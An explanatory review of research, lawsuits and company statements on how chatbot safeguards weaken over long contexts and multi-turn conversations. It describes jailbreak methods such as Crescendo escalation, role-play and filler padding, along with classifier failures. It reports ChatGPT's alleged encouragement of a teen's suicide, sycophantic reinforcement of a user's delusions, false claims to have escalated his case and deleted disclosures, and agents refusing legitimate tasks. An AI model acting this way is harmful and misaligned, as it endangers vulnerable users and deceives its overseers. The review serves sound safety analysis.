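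The results for the same model without an instruction also fit the theory poorly. It resisted the jailbreak 45% of the time with no filler, 53% with 8,192 tokens, 51% with 16,384, 46% with 32,768 and 36% with 65,536. The harmless text raised resistance at first and lowered it below the no-filler rate only at the greatest length. Lowet and Kurzeja did not measure attention in this test, and three-quarters of the model's layers use linear attention, which needs less computation and does not divide attention according to the formula above. They also tested only one family of jailbreak prompts, because padding alone greatly changed the model's resistance to the others.

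According to *FocuSFT* (2026), tokens at the beginning and end of a context receive more attention than those in the middle, whether or not they are relevant. A system prompt comes first, so it should be among the last parts of the context to lose attention. But models also put attention they don't need elsewhere on the first few tokens, so high attention there does not show that the model is following the instructions.

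*LongGuard* provides the most thorough measurements, though it studied classifiers rather than chat models. When harmless filler expanded the input from about 250 words to about 32,000, the share of harmful passages that 15 classifiers caught fell from 76% to 25%. When copies of the harmful passage filled the same space instead, the share fell only from 85% to 67.5%. Dilution by harmless text therefore seems to cause most of the loss, and length itself a smaller part. *Overflip* (2026) found that repeating the same content can also reverse a classifier's verdict, which dilution cannot explain.

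In six of the classifiers, the harmful passage's share of attention fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level, while in most of them attention to the surrounding template and instructions fell only slightly. This contradicts the usual explanation that early instructions lose attention as the context grows.

LongGuard also includes interventions, which are stronger evidence than measurements. Keeping only the harmful passage raised detection from 48% to 70%, while keeping the same amount of random filler instead lowered it to 24%. Increasing attention to the passage in a small set of heads raised detection by up to 6.4 percentage points, and doing so in randomly chosen heads did not help. Attention therefore influences the verdict, but a gain of 6.4 points is small beside a loss of about 50, so the tested heads explain only part of the failure.

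Unlike a classifier, a chat model has to answer a request as well as judge it. In models that reason before answering, *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) found that attention to the harmful part of a request fell as harmless reasoning grew from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens. But the results of Fu and colleagues do not fit simple dilution. The models they tested could find and combine information scattered through 64,000 tokens, and its position made little difference. The models must have attended to it enough to understand the objective. Perhaps refusing requires a stronger signal than understanding does, but this is conjecture, and it is especially hard to check in the leading commercial models because outside researchers cannot inspect their attention.

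### Other reasons a refusal rate can change

The most obvious alternative explanation is that the model has become less capable, and this applies most to the agent results. A refusal rate is hard to interpret unless researchers also report what the model can still do. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents on long tasks, finds that agents cannot be ranked by safety on refusal frequency alone. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.6 completed only 4% of unsafe tasks but also refused 17% of legitimate ones, and some agents refused at first and complied later. The benchmark varies the number of steps rather than the amount of harmless text, so it cannot isolate the effect of length.

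Filters outside the model are harder to rule out. Hadeliya and colleagues reached three of their four models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to other companies' models, and Fu and colleagues used it for all 15. Any company in that chain may run a classifier. If the classifier misses harmful text in a long input, as LongGuard's did, more harmful answers will get through even if the model's own safety training works as before. Kim and colleagues left out most commercial models for this reason, so their findings come almost entirely from open models.

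Many of the largest effects occur in small or old models. GPT-4.1-nano is a low-cost model, Qwen3.5-4B is smaller still, and developers have since replaced every model that LongSafety tested. Fu and colleagues tested the newest commercial models of these studies, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, but not GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 or the latest Claude models. Their longest context was only about 6% of a million-token window. Their results can't safely be extrapolated to longer contexts, because Grok 4 Fast's behavior changed abruptly between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens.

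Finally, other language models did most of the grading. GPT-4.1-nano judged the refusals of three of the four agents, including its own. It missed cases in which GPT-5 had declined by offering a harmless alternative, so Hadeliya and colleagues had GPT-4o grade those answers with stricter instructions. This means the GPT-5 figures are not strictly comparable with the rest. Fu and colleagues found that three automated judges gave identical scores at least 96% of the time, but judges that agree can all make the same mistakes. LongSafety's grader was right on 92% of a test set of 500 human-checked answers. An 8% error rate matters little when safe answers fall from 91% to 40%, but it is larger than the entire five-point decline that Fu and colleagues found for plainly stated requests.

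## Why do safeguards slip over many turns?

Most of the length tests gave the model its material in one input. In an ordinary conversation the text arrives in pieces, and the model answers each piece before it sees the next. Safeguards can fail in such a conversation while the context window is still almost empty, because turns and tokens measure different things. Five exchanges with the recipe assistant came to 1,500 tokens, or 0.15% of a million-token window. Pasting in a long novel can take several hundred thousand tokens and only one turn. (Researchers usually count a user's message and the model's reply together as one turn, and the figures below follow them.)

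### Failures within a few turns

Cisco researchers got ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to give information about biological weapons within five turns by gradually steering the conversation, according to *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, a July 2026 article in The Next Web that relies on the Wall Street Journal. Even at 2,000 tokens per exchange, five turns would fill only 1% of a million-token context window, so this kind of failure doesn't require a full context window.

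The article combines the five-turn result with figures from a broader study, with no five-turn limit, that the networking and security company Cisco published in May. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested 15 commercial models with 2,006 single prompts each and 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total, in which the attacker could adapt to the model's answers. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded against seven of the models.

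| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

GPT-5.4 looks almost as safe as Claude Opus 4.5 on single prompts but much less safe in conversation. This is a good reason to score conversations separately, as Anthropic does in its system cards. But all three Amazon models in the study did better in conversation, so extra turns don't weaken every model. The two tests also used different prompts, so the gap between them reflects wording and tactics as well as the number of turns.

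Conley and Chang tested the models without the system prompts and filters of a finished product, and deliberately included prompts known to be difficult. Their percentages are useful for comparing models but don't show how often attacks succeed in practice. Cisco had earlier tested eight open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* reports that multi-turn attacks on these models succeeded two to ten times as often as single prompts.

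### How earlier answers affect later ones

Researchers have known about gradual escalation since at least April 2024, when Russinovich, Salem and Eldan described Crescendo, an attack of this kind, in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. They reported high success rates against ChatGPT, two Gemini models, two Llama models and Anthropic's chat model, and built a tool to automate the attack.

One explanation is that a model judges each request against what it has already accepted. Suppose a user asks for help with a negative restaurant review. The first edit makes it blunter, the next makes it sarcastic, and the fifth insults the chef. Each version is only slightly harsher than what the model has already written, but the model might have refused to write the insult if the user had asked for it first.

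*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) compared the internal activity behind a model's final answer in a Crescendo conversation with the activity behind ordinary harmless and harmful answers. The activity behind the harmful Crescendo answer was closer to the harmless group. When the model received only the last message, its activity formed a separate cluster. This could explain why circuit breakers, a defence that acts on a model's internal activity, did not carry over from single-turn attacks to Crescendo. But the measurements don't show that this shift causes the model to comply.

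A harmless opening has little effect if the harmful request is still explicit. *ALTSTEER* (2026) placed one harmless question and its answer before explicit harmful requests on a related topic. An internal signal linked to refusal was active for 93.0% of the requests when they were sent alone and 89.5% when they followed the harmless exchange. Escalation probably depends on making the final request look mild in context, which leaves less for the safeguard to detect.

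Consistency is another possible mechanism. A model's earlier answers are part of the text it continues, so complying once may make it more likely to comply again, much as invented examples do in many-shot jailbreaking. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) cites an experiment by Meincke and colleagues in which the share of objectionable requests that GPT-5 mini did not refuse rose from 32.7% to 65.8% with scripted earlier compliance.

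An early refusal may also make later refusals more likely. Jordan cites a study by Singhania and colleagues in which attacks succeeded 6.6% of the time after an opening refusal, compared with 54.7% otherwise. That comparison is observational, and the conversations that began with a refusal may have contained more obviously harmful requests. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) found that a firm refusal in the first turn did not make the conversation as a whole safer.

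Jordan's own experiment is better controlled because the final question stays the same and only the earlier exchange changes. It used nine commercial models and 60 questions that asked for a negative opinion about a type of real institution. Asking one harmless question first made every model less likely to answer the opinion question, by an average of 17.8 percentage points.

In another condition, the model first refused a more extreme version of the same question. Claude Opus 5 then answered the milder version 65.8% of the time, up from 29.3% when asked directly, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 24.7% to 1.7%. If both models were trying to stay consistent with their earlier answers, they differed in what they treated as consistent. The result may not extend to harmful requests, because the models were asked only for opinions. For public benchmark requests that the models had sometimes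 refused, an earlier refusal did not significantly raise any model's compliance.

The remaining mechanism is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user. Each concession stays in the context, and the next answer can build on it. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a conversation about AI consciousness in which Qwen 3 32B, an open model from Alibaba, hedged at first. The user, who was not trying to jailbreak the model, kept objecting to its caution and later mentioned that relatives were worried. By then the model was calling the user a "pioneer" and saying that a relative couldn't see what the user saw.

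### Measuring drift inside a model

That conversation comes from a study of drift that Lu and Gallagher's team did through MATS, a research training programme, and a fellowship at Anthropic. They wanted to know whether a model that starts behaving badly has moved away from its usual character as a helpful assistant.

First, the researchers had three open models play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost, and recorded each model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it produces text. They averaged the activations for each role and for the model's normal behaviour. Subtracting the average across roles from the normal average gave a direction they call the Assistant Axis. A model's position on the axis measures how closely its current activations resemble those of its normal behaviour.

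The researchers then ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas, with another AI model playing the user. The models stayed near their normal position when helping with code or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The pattern held for all three models tested and all three models that played the user. OpenAI has also acknowledged failures in long emotional conversations.

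The results give little sign that a model's previous position strongly affects its next one, as it should if drift built up with each turn. The content of the latest user message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its last answer. Requests for practical help kept the models close to their normal behaviour, while emotional disclosures and pressure to reflect on their own nature moved them away from it.

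History could still have an indirect effect, because what a user writes depends on what the model has just said. But drift can also reverse as a conversation gets longer. In one test, a jailbreak put Qwen in the role of an insider-trading broker, and it answered several unethical questions. After a series of ordinary practical questions, it returned to its normal range and refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs.

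To check whether position predicts harm, the researchers gave Qwen a role in the first turn and asked a harmful question in the second, using 2,750 opening turns and 440 harmful questions. The further Qwen was from its normal position after the first turn, the more often it gave a harmful answer in the second, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Position therefore explained only about 15% to 27% of the variation. The role itself also mattered, because the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but Qwen gave more harmful answers as the demon.

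### What happens when researchers limit drift

The researchers also developed activation capping, which stops a model from moving too far along the axis. At selected layers, it changes the activation h as follows:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to a length of one, ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position on it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the model is at 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds two units along v. If the model is at 7, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. The τ that worked best was close to the average position of the model's normal answers, so capping adjusts many of those too.

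Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on 1,100 combinations of harmful questions and jailbreaks that assign the model a persona. Scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall. The reduction is large, but many attacks would still succeed. Without capping, these jailbreaks worked between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, so a 60% cut would leave a success rate of at least 26%. The researchers also chose the capping settings for their performance on these same tests, so new attacks might be harder to stop.

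The 60% figure doesn't measure protection against gradual drift, because the jailbreaks in that test assigned the persona outright. The evidence on drift comes from a few conversations replayed with the same user messages and capping switched on. In those replays, Qwen no longer encouraged the user's beliefs about AI consciousness, and both Qwen and Llama encouraged isolated users to seek contact with other people. These results are promising, but there are too few to estimate a failure rate.

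None of the three models was a leading commercial system, and none used step-by-step reasoning in the tests. The method also needs access to a model's activations, which outside researchers don't have for closed models. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) later found that in Qwen3-32B, limits set using English text do not transfer to other languages, so a developer would have to calibrate them for more than one language.

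### One prompt or many turns?

The most direct way to isolate the effect of turns is to keep the words the same and change only the number of messages. *Speak Out of Turn* (2024) came close to this. It took harmful objectives that researchers had divided into smaller questions and put all the questions for each objective into one message. The answers were significantly less harmful than when the questions were sent separately, so splitting up the objective could not explain the whole effect. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) also found that identical content could produce different results in one message and in several, and that a model that resisted one format did not necessarily resist the other. Both studies tested models that are now long out of date.

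Dividing a task across several messages can also make a model less competent. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) carefully tests this on ordinary tasks by splitting a complete instruction into short messages. The first message gives the overall goal, and each later one adds a detail. A safety test built this way would need matching harmless tasks for comparison, as the length tests did.

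Newer comparisons disagree about whether single-turn or multi-turn attacks are more dangerous. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports that messages that seem harmless individually can defeat safeguards in conversations of two to six turns. Its single-turn comparison used newly written attack prompts with the same aims, so the wording changed along with the number of turns.

*Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) used automated methods to provoke three kinds of unwanted behaviour in five models. The multi-turn method did better on all five models for one kind of behaviour, but the single-turn method did better on four of the five for another, in one case by 96% to 30%. Multi-turn testing still found failures that single-turn testing missed, so it was useful even where its success rate was lower.

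The results for agents are similarly mixed. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compared eight models' single-turn and multi-turn refusal rates on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful agent tasks. The rates differed by an average of 6.3 percentage points. Four models refused more in the multi-turn test and four refused less. The prompts and tools differed between the two tests, so the paper does not treat this as a controlled comparison.

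*SafeDialBench* (2025) reports that safety scores stay stable for three or four turns and then fall sharply, which it attributes to harmless turns gradually changing what the model expects. But the scores could also fall because the harmful request arrives at that point, so plotting failures against the turn number may not show when safeguards give way.

*MUSE* (2026) shows how much the number of turns before a model complies depends on the attack. Against Gemini 3 Flash, Crescendo averaged 6.4 turns and another method averaged 3.8, counting only successful runs. An attack that saves its harmful request for later can't succeed in the first turn, however weak the safeguard is.

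### Could repeated attempts explain it?

Sceptics can argue that a conversation gives an attacker more chances but does not itself weaken the safeguards. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^5, which is about 23% when p is 5%.

This formula gives 10.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 87.6% for Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning when applied to Cisco's single-prompt results. Cisco measured multi-turn rates of 11.2% and 88.3%, so repetition alone could account for the whole increase in these two models. The formula does not fit GPT-5.4, for which it gives 13% and Cisco measured 24.7%, or Nova 2 Lite, for which it gives 87.5% and Cisco measured 7.9%. The calculation is only a rough check because it assumes five attempts and treats them as independent, whereas a model that refuses a request once will often refuse it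 again.

Changes of framing also matter. Cisco's multi-turn attacks included role-play and attempts to reframe a refusal, neither of which requires gradual escalation. Across all 15 models, role-play or persona attacks succeeded 29.9% of the time, compared with 20.0% for Crescendo-style escalation.

*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of extra attempts directly. It ran five multi-turn methods on 159 harmful requests, first with up to 50 interactions, then with at most ten and with limits on retries and restarts. Against GPT-5, the success rates of four methods fell by 6 to 35 percentage points under the tighter limits. Crescendo's hardly changed, going from 24.1% to 24.8%.

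One method's success rate against GPT-5 also fell from 71% to 12% when Zhang and colleagues required three automated judges to agree that an attack had worked. With both the limits and the stricter scoring, the five methods succeeded between 8% and 25% of the time against GPT-5, compared with 24% to 81% under their original conditions. Extra attempts and lenient scoring therefore accounted for much of the reported success. Crescendo's stable result suggests that gradual escalation does not depend on many attempts, but the study did not give a single-prompt attack the same ten interactions, so it can't show how much the conversation added.

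*Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (Wei, Lee and Erichson, 2026), which shares two authors with that study, tested how much of a successful conversation is necessary. The researchers removed the attacker's earliest messages, sent the rest unchanged in a new conversation, and let the model write new answers. On average, about half the messages were enough to reach the same result. In 111 successful five-turn attacks, the necessary share was 51%. For more than half of the two-turn attacks, the last message alone was enough. The earlier message may have helped the attacker find the right final one, but the attack worked without it in the conversation.

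This only partly supports the sceptics' case, because many of the longer attacks still needed some of their history. The method may also underestimate how much history they needed. Wei and colleagues looked for the shortest version that worked, and because a model's answers vary between runs, each shorter version they tried was another chance for the attack to succeed by luck.

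## What has OpenAI said about long conversations in ChatGPT?

On 26 August 2025, OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones, because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT may correctly point someone to a hotline when they first mention suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

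OpenAI did not say how often this happens, how long a conversation has to be, or what causes it. "Many messages" could mean fifty in an evening or several thousand in a month. A chat doesn't change the model's weights, so the training can't degrade during one. The problem could come from the amount of text, the user's persistence, the model's earlier answers or the loss of the opening messages, and OpenAI's statement is consistent with all four.

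OpenAI also wrote that it had "learned over time" about the weakness, so it knew before that August, but it did not say for how long. Separately, it said that the classifiers that block harmful answers sometimes underestimated how serious the content was. OpenAI did not connect this problem to length, but the *LongGuard* results suggest the two could be related, since the classifiers in that study missed far more harmful text in long inputs.

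### The Raine lawsuit

OpenAI published the statement the day Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who died by suicide in April 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they filed in San Francisco and claimed wrongful death, negligence and strict products liability, which can make a company responsible for a defective product even if it was not careless.

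The parents allege that, during months of conversations, ChatGPT encouraged their son to take his own life. In October 2025 they amended their complaint to allege intentional misconduct. *News Alert* (2025), their lawyers' summary of the amended complaint, alleges that OpenAI twice loosened its written rules for ChatGPT's behaviour so that people would keep using it. According to the summary, the rules originally required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm. The May 2024 version instructed it not to "change or quit the conversation", and the February 2025 version instructed it to "take care in risky situations". Edelson, a lawyer for the family, told TIME that OpenAI had cut months of testing to a week so that it could launch ahead of Google.

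The lawyers say that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to 200 in March and 300 in April, and that the share containing self-harm language rose from 1.6% to 11% and then 17% over the same months. That would be an increase from at most about one such chat a day to about 51. These figures don't show whether ChatGPT's answers got worse as a conversation got longer.

The lawyers cite OpenAI's August statement but overstate its scope. They call it an admission about "multi-turn conversations", which they say is how everyone uses ChatGPT, whereas OpenAI had written about long ones. Their main theory doesn't depend on length. If the rules told ChatGPT to keep talking, a harmful answer could have come from a model that was following its rules. The two explanations could also combine, because a model that isn't allowed to end a conversation about suicide will have more long ones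 on the subject.

OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam's death. In its November 2025 court answer, the company said that a full reading of the chats shows the death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot that he had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he first used it. OpenAI also blamed misuse, arguing that its terms of use prohibit asking for advice about self-harm, as Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI denies ChatGPT's responsibility in lawsuit over liability for teen's suicide* reports. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the family's complaint included "selective portions of his chats that require more context", and that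 the company had given the transcripts to the court under seal.

The figure of 100 referrals, even if it is exact, is weak evidence about whether ChatGPT's safeguards weakened as conversations grew longer. A model that behaved as in OpenAI's hotline example would refer the user to help many times and still give a harmful answer later. To assess context saturation, we would need to know where in each conversation the referrals and failures occurred, and neither side has presented that count.

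No court has reported a finding on any of this. In February 2026, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) dealt with a group of ChatGPT cases, including the Raines'. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that the judge agreed to coordinate twelve suits and paused them until a trial judge took over. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reports that there were about two dozen suits by July, that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, and that the litigation could last for years. In August, the new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

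Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October, following a suit by Florida in June. Their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Four more private suits filed that week were likely to join the California proceeding. No trial date has been reported for the Raine case.

### Allan Brooks's million words

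Allan Brooks, who survived a very long exchange with ChatGPT in May 2025, also brought one of the coordinated cases. He later gave the transcripts to Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher. Adler (2025) puts them at more than a million words in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*. Over nearly a month, ChatGPT persuaded Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands, that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet, and that signals from his future self showed he could not die. It also urged him to contact the National Security Agency.

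Brooks was not attempting a jailbreak. His case resembles Qwen's conversation about AI consciousness in *The Assistant Axis*, except that Brooks was a real person and his exchange was far longer.

When Brooks realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT to report it to OpenAI. ChatGPT answered that it would "escalate this conversation internally", and a few hours later it repeated that it had submitted several critical flags for human review. These claims were false, and OpenAI confirmed to Adler by email that ChatGPT has no such function. Brooks then wrote to the company's support team, which first explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him and then sent a general message about errors in ChatGPT's answers. Adler also reports that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, so software could have detected at least part of the problem.

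In Brooks's own suit, Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025) alleges that he had no earlier mental illness and that OpenAI knowingly designed ChatGPT to be addictive and sycophantic. Like the claims in the Raine case, these are allegations. The transcripts are better evidence because they record what ChatGPT wrote, and OpenAI has confirmed that the promises about escalation were false.

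The transcripts show that serious failures can build up over a long exchange without an attacker, but not that the length caused them. By Google's ratio of words to tokens, a million words is about 1.25 to 1.67 million tokens, more than even GPT-6 Astra can take in at once, so the whole exchange can't have fit in ChatGPT's context window by the end. Its answers may have suffered because the opening was no longer in context, because each flattering answer made the next more likely, or because the model was inclined to flatter from the first message. Replaying the late messages in a new chat, as Wei and colleagues did with jailbreaks, would help separate these causes. This is also a single case that became known because it went badly, and nobody has compared it with a sample of equally long conversations in which nothing went wrong.

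### "Over 95% reliability"

OpenAI first responded to the August problem with product changes. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published a week later, the company announced that it would send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models and introduce parental controls. On 3 October it updated ChatGPT's default model, a version of GPT-5.

OpenAI published its first figure for long conversations at the end of that month, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company built a set of long conversations from real-world scenarios, chosen as the most likely to make the model fail, and estimated that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability in longer conversations". According to the chart's caption, the October model was safer than earlier ones when users asked for self-harm or suicide instructions, and its safety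 held up better as conversations grew longer.

The 95% figure is encouraging, particularly because OpenAI chose the conversations to be hard. But OpenAI does not explain in the text what "reliability" measures. If 95% is the share of whole conversations without a failure, then one difficult conversation in twenty contains a failure. If it is the share of individual answers, far more conversations would contain one, because a long conversation includes many answers. With 20 risky requests and an independent 5% chance of failure at each, the chance of at least one bad answer is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%.

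The other results in the same publication make the figure harder to interpret. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, OpenAI's automated graders scored the new model at 91%, up from 77% for the previous version of GPT-5. OpenAI did not state how long these conversations were. The model scored lower on this more general set than on the long conversations, which is the opposite of what OpenAI had described in August. This is more likely because the two tests measured different things than because the model does better in long conversations. The long test concerned requests for instructions, which the model has to decline. The general test probably also covered things like whether the answer was supportive and pointed to help, since OpenAI says that it rated answers on several safety conditions.

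Clinicians found a smaller improvement than the automated graders did. They compared 630 answers on suicide and self-harm and judged that the newer model gave 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so no model could satisfy all of them on every answer. OpenAI did not break down these results by conversation length either.

Small failure rates matter here because ChatGPT has so many users. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use it each week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put the number of weekly users at more than 900 million in February 2026. If the share was still 0.15% then, about 1.35 million people a week had such conversations. We can't use the test scores to estimate how many of them received a bad answer,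 because OpenAI selected the tests for difficulty and says that their error rates are not typical of real use.

### Training on context and safety summaries

In the same February update, OpenAI wrote that it was developing tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) described a different problem, in which a single message may look harmless while the pattern across a long conversation, or across several, is worrying.

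The August statement was about a model that recognises the danger at first but later answers badly. In the newer problem, the final request may look so ordinary that the model has no reason to refuse unless it connects the request with something the user wrote much earlier. For example, someone might tell ChatGPT that he wants to hurt a colleague, talk about other things for an hour, and then ask when an office building usually empties. A long context makes this failure more likely if the earlier message is hard to find or has dropped out of the window, but it can also contain the evidence the model needs.

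OpenAI presented its solution in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (14 May 2026). As part of this, the company worked with mental health experts to train ChatGPT to notice warning signs that emerge over a conversation and to use them when it interprets a later request. ChatGPT can then calm the situation down, withhold the dangerous details or suggest something safer.

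The other part is what OpenAI calls safety summaries, which carry information from one conversation to another. A separate model, trained for safety reasoning, writes a short factual note when a conversation contains something that may matter later. If the man in the example asked about the office building in a new chat three days later, ChatGPT would not have the transcript of the threat but could have the note. The notes cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI says that it keeps them for a limited time, uses them only where there is a serious safety concern, and does not use them to personalise answers. It does not say whether they also help within a single chat that exceeds the context window.

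OpenAI reported that in long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Across separate conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI published no starting rates, so readers can't tell how safe the model now is. A 50% gain could be a rise from 20% to 30%, which leaves the model failing in most cases, or from 60% to 90%, which leaves it failing in one of ten.

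The gains limit how high the starting rates could have been, because no model can give safe responses more than 100% of the time. The table shows the highest possible starting rate for each test, depending on whether OpenAI meant a relative gain or a gain in percentage points.

| Test | Reported gain | Highest starting rate if the gain is relative | Highest starting rate if it is in percentage points |
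|---|---|---|---|
| One long conversation, suicide and self-harm | 50% | 67% | 50% |
| One long conversation, harm to others | 16% | 86% | 84% |
| Separate conversations, suicide and self-harm | 39% | 72% | 61% |
| Separate conversations, harm to others | 52% | 66% | 48% |

So before the update, the model gave the intended response in at most two-thirds of the long conversations about suicide and self-harm in this test. (This limit would not apply if OpenAI meant that unsafe responses had fallen by half, but it did not write that.) A model that started above 95% could not have improved by 50%, so the May test must have been much harder for the model than the October test. The October figure therefore can't be applied to long conversations in general. ChatGPT may have reliably declined open requests for instructions late in a chat but often failed to recognise disguised or ambiguous ones.

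OpenAI also does not say whether "long" meant 20 messages or 2,000, and it gives no results for the same requests in short conversations. The update may have made ChatGPT safer by the same amount at every length, in which case its safeguards would still weaken as much over long conversations as they did when OpenAI described the problem in August. To rule this out, OpenAI would have to publish the rate of safe responses at several lengths, before and after the update. OpenAI ran the tests itself, using conversations it had written to imitate high-risk situations.

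OpenAI reported that, in more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistake in a summary could make ChatGPT suspicious of an innocent user in a later chat. The scores also don't account for summaries the system should have written but didn't. In ordinary chats, users showed no meaningful preference between answers with and without the summaries, so the summaries seem to do little harm to everyone else.

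### Tests by outsiders

The clearest independent finding about conversation length dates from November 2025, before the May update, when Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, and Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI as sources of mental health support for teenagers. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) reports that the chatbots handled explicit suicide and self-harm content better than before, but rates the overall risk as unacceptable. In longer conversations resembling real teenage use, "performance degraded dramatically", according to a passage quoted in Harrison Dupré's *Report Finds That Leading Chatbots Are a Disaster for Teens*. Common Sense Media's *Major AI Chatbots Unsafe for Teen Mental Health Support* asks companies to "fix guardrail degradation in long conversations".

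This supports OpenAI's August statement and extends it to the other companies' chatbots. It is also consistent with the gap between OpenAI's October and May results, since a chatbot can get better at handling explicit requests and still miss a risk that emerges slowly. But it is a judgement about realistic conversations, in which the subject and the user's condition change as the conversation gets longer, so it can't isolate length as the cause.

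Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT again between July and September 2026, before and after OpenAI introduced special settings for teenagers. The tests, reported in *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), used more than 4,000 prompts and included some long conversations. In one experiment, testers posed as teenagers in crisis on more than a dozen new accounts and talked to ChatGPT for between five minutes and an hour. They wanted to see when OpenAI would alert a parent, not whether the answers got worse.

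No alert came, however long the conversation ran, although the testers explicitly described suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating from the first few exchanges. The only four alerts in the whole study went to parents linked to accounts that had been tested for weeks. Common Sense Media concluded that alerts depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is. OpenAI replied that a parent's account must have been linked for about three hours before alerts work. That can't be the full explanation, because some of the accounts that triggered no alerts had been linked for longer. If Common Sense Media is right, the alerts, unlike the model, work worst at the start.

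The study also tested the reminders to take a break, which OpenAI had listed in August 2025 among its protections for very long sessions. In nearly 2,000 prompts after the launch, testers saw two reminders, each in a single chat of more than 150 messages, or about an hour and a half. They saw none in three-hour sessions with close to 400 prompts spread over several chats. The reminders seem to depend on the length of one chat, so a teenager who keeps opening new chats may never see them.

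The quality of the answers is harder to relate to conversation length. Psychiatrists marked 201 prompts as needing a crisis resource, and the share of answers that named a hotline fell from 33% before the launch to 23% after it. For suicide and self-harm, it fell from 88% to 77%. OpenAI's August example was also about naming a hotline, but Common Sense Media compared two periods, not early and late messages. OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between July and September, so the new settings may not have caused the drop.

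One exchange is relevant to OpenAI's attempt to make ChatGPT remember warning signs. A tester described going three days without sleep and hearing voices, then claimed to be joking and asked ChatGPT to forget it. ChatGPT recommended talking to an adult but also said it had removed the disclosures from memory. It is unclear whether such a request would delete a safety summary. ChatGPT's claim to have deleted the disclosures is weak evidence, because it also made false claims to Allan Brooks about its ability to report his case.

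## What do developers' system cards measure about long conversations?

A system card is a report on a new model's tests and safeguards, published by its developer with the model. Anthropic's cards give separate scores for single messages and whole conversations, and the two can differ widely. In tests on suicide and self-harm, Claude Fable 5.1 gave a harmless answer to 99.30% of single messages but behaved properly from start to finish in only 60% of conversations. The conversation score rose to 94% on claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer app, which adds a system prompt.

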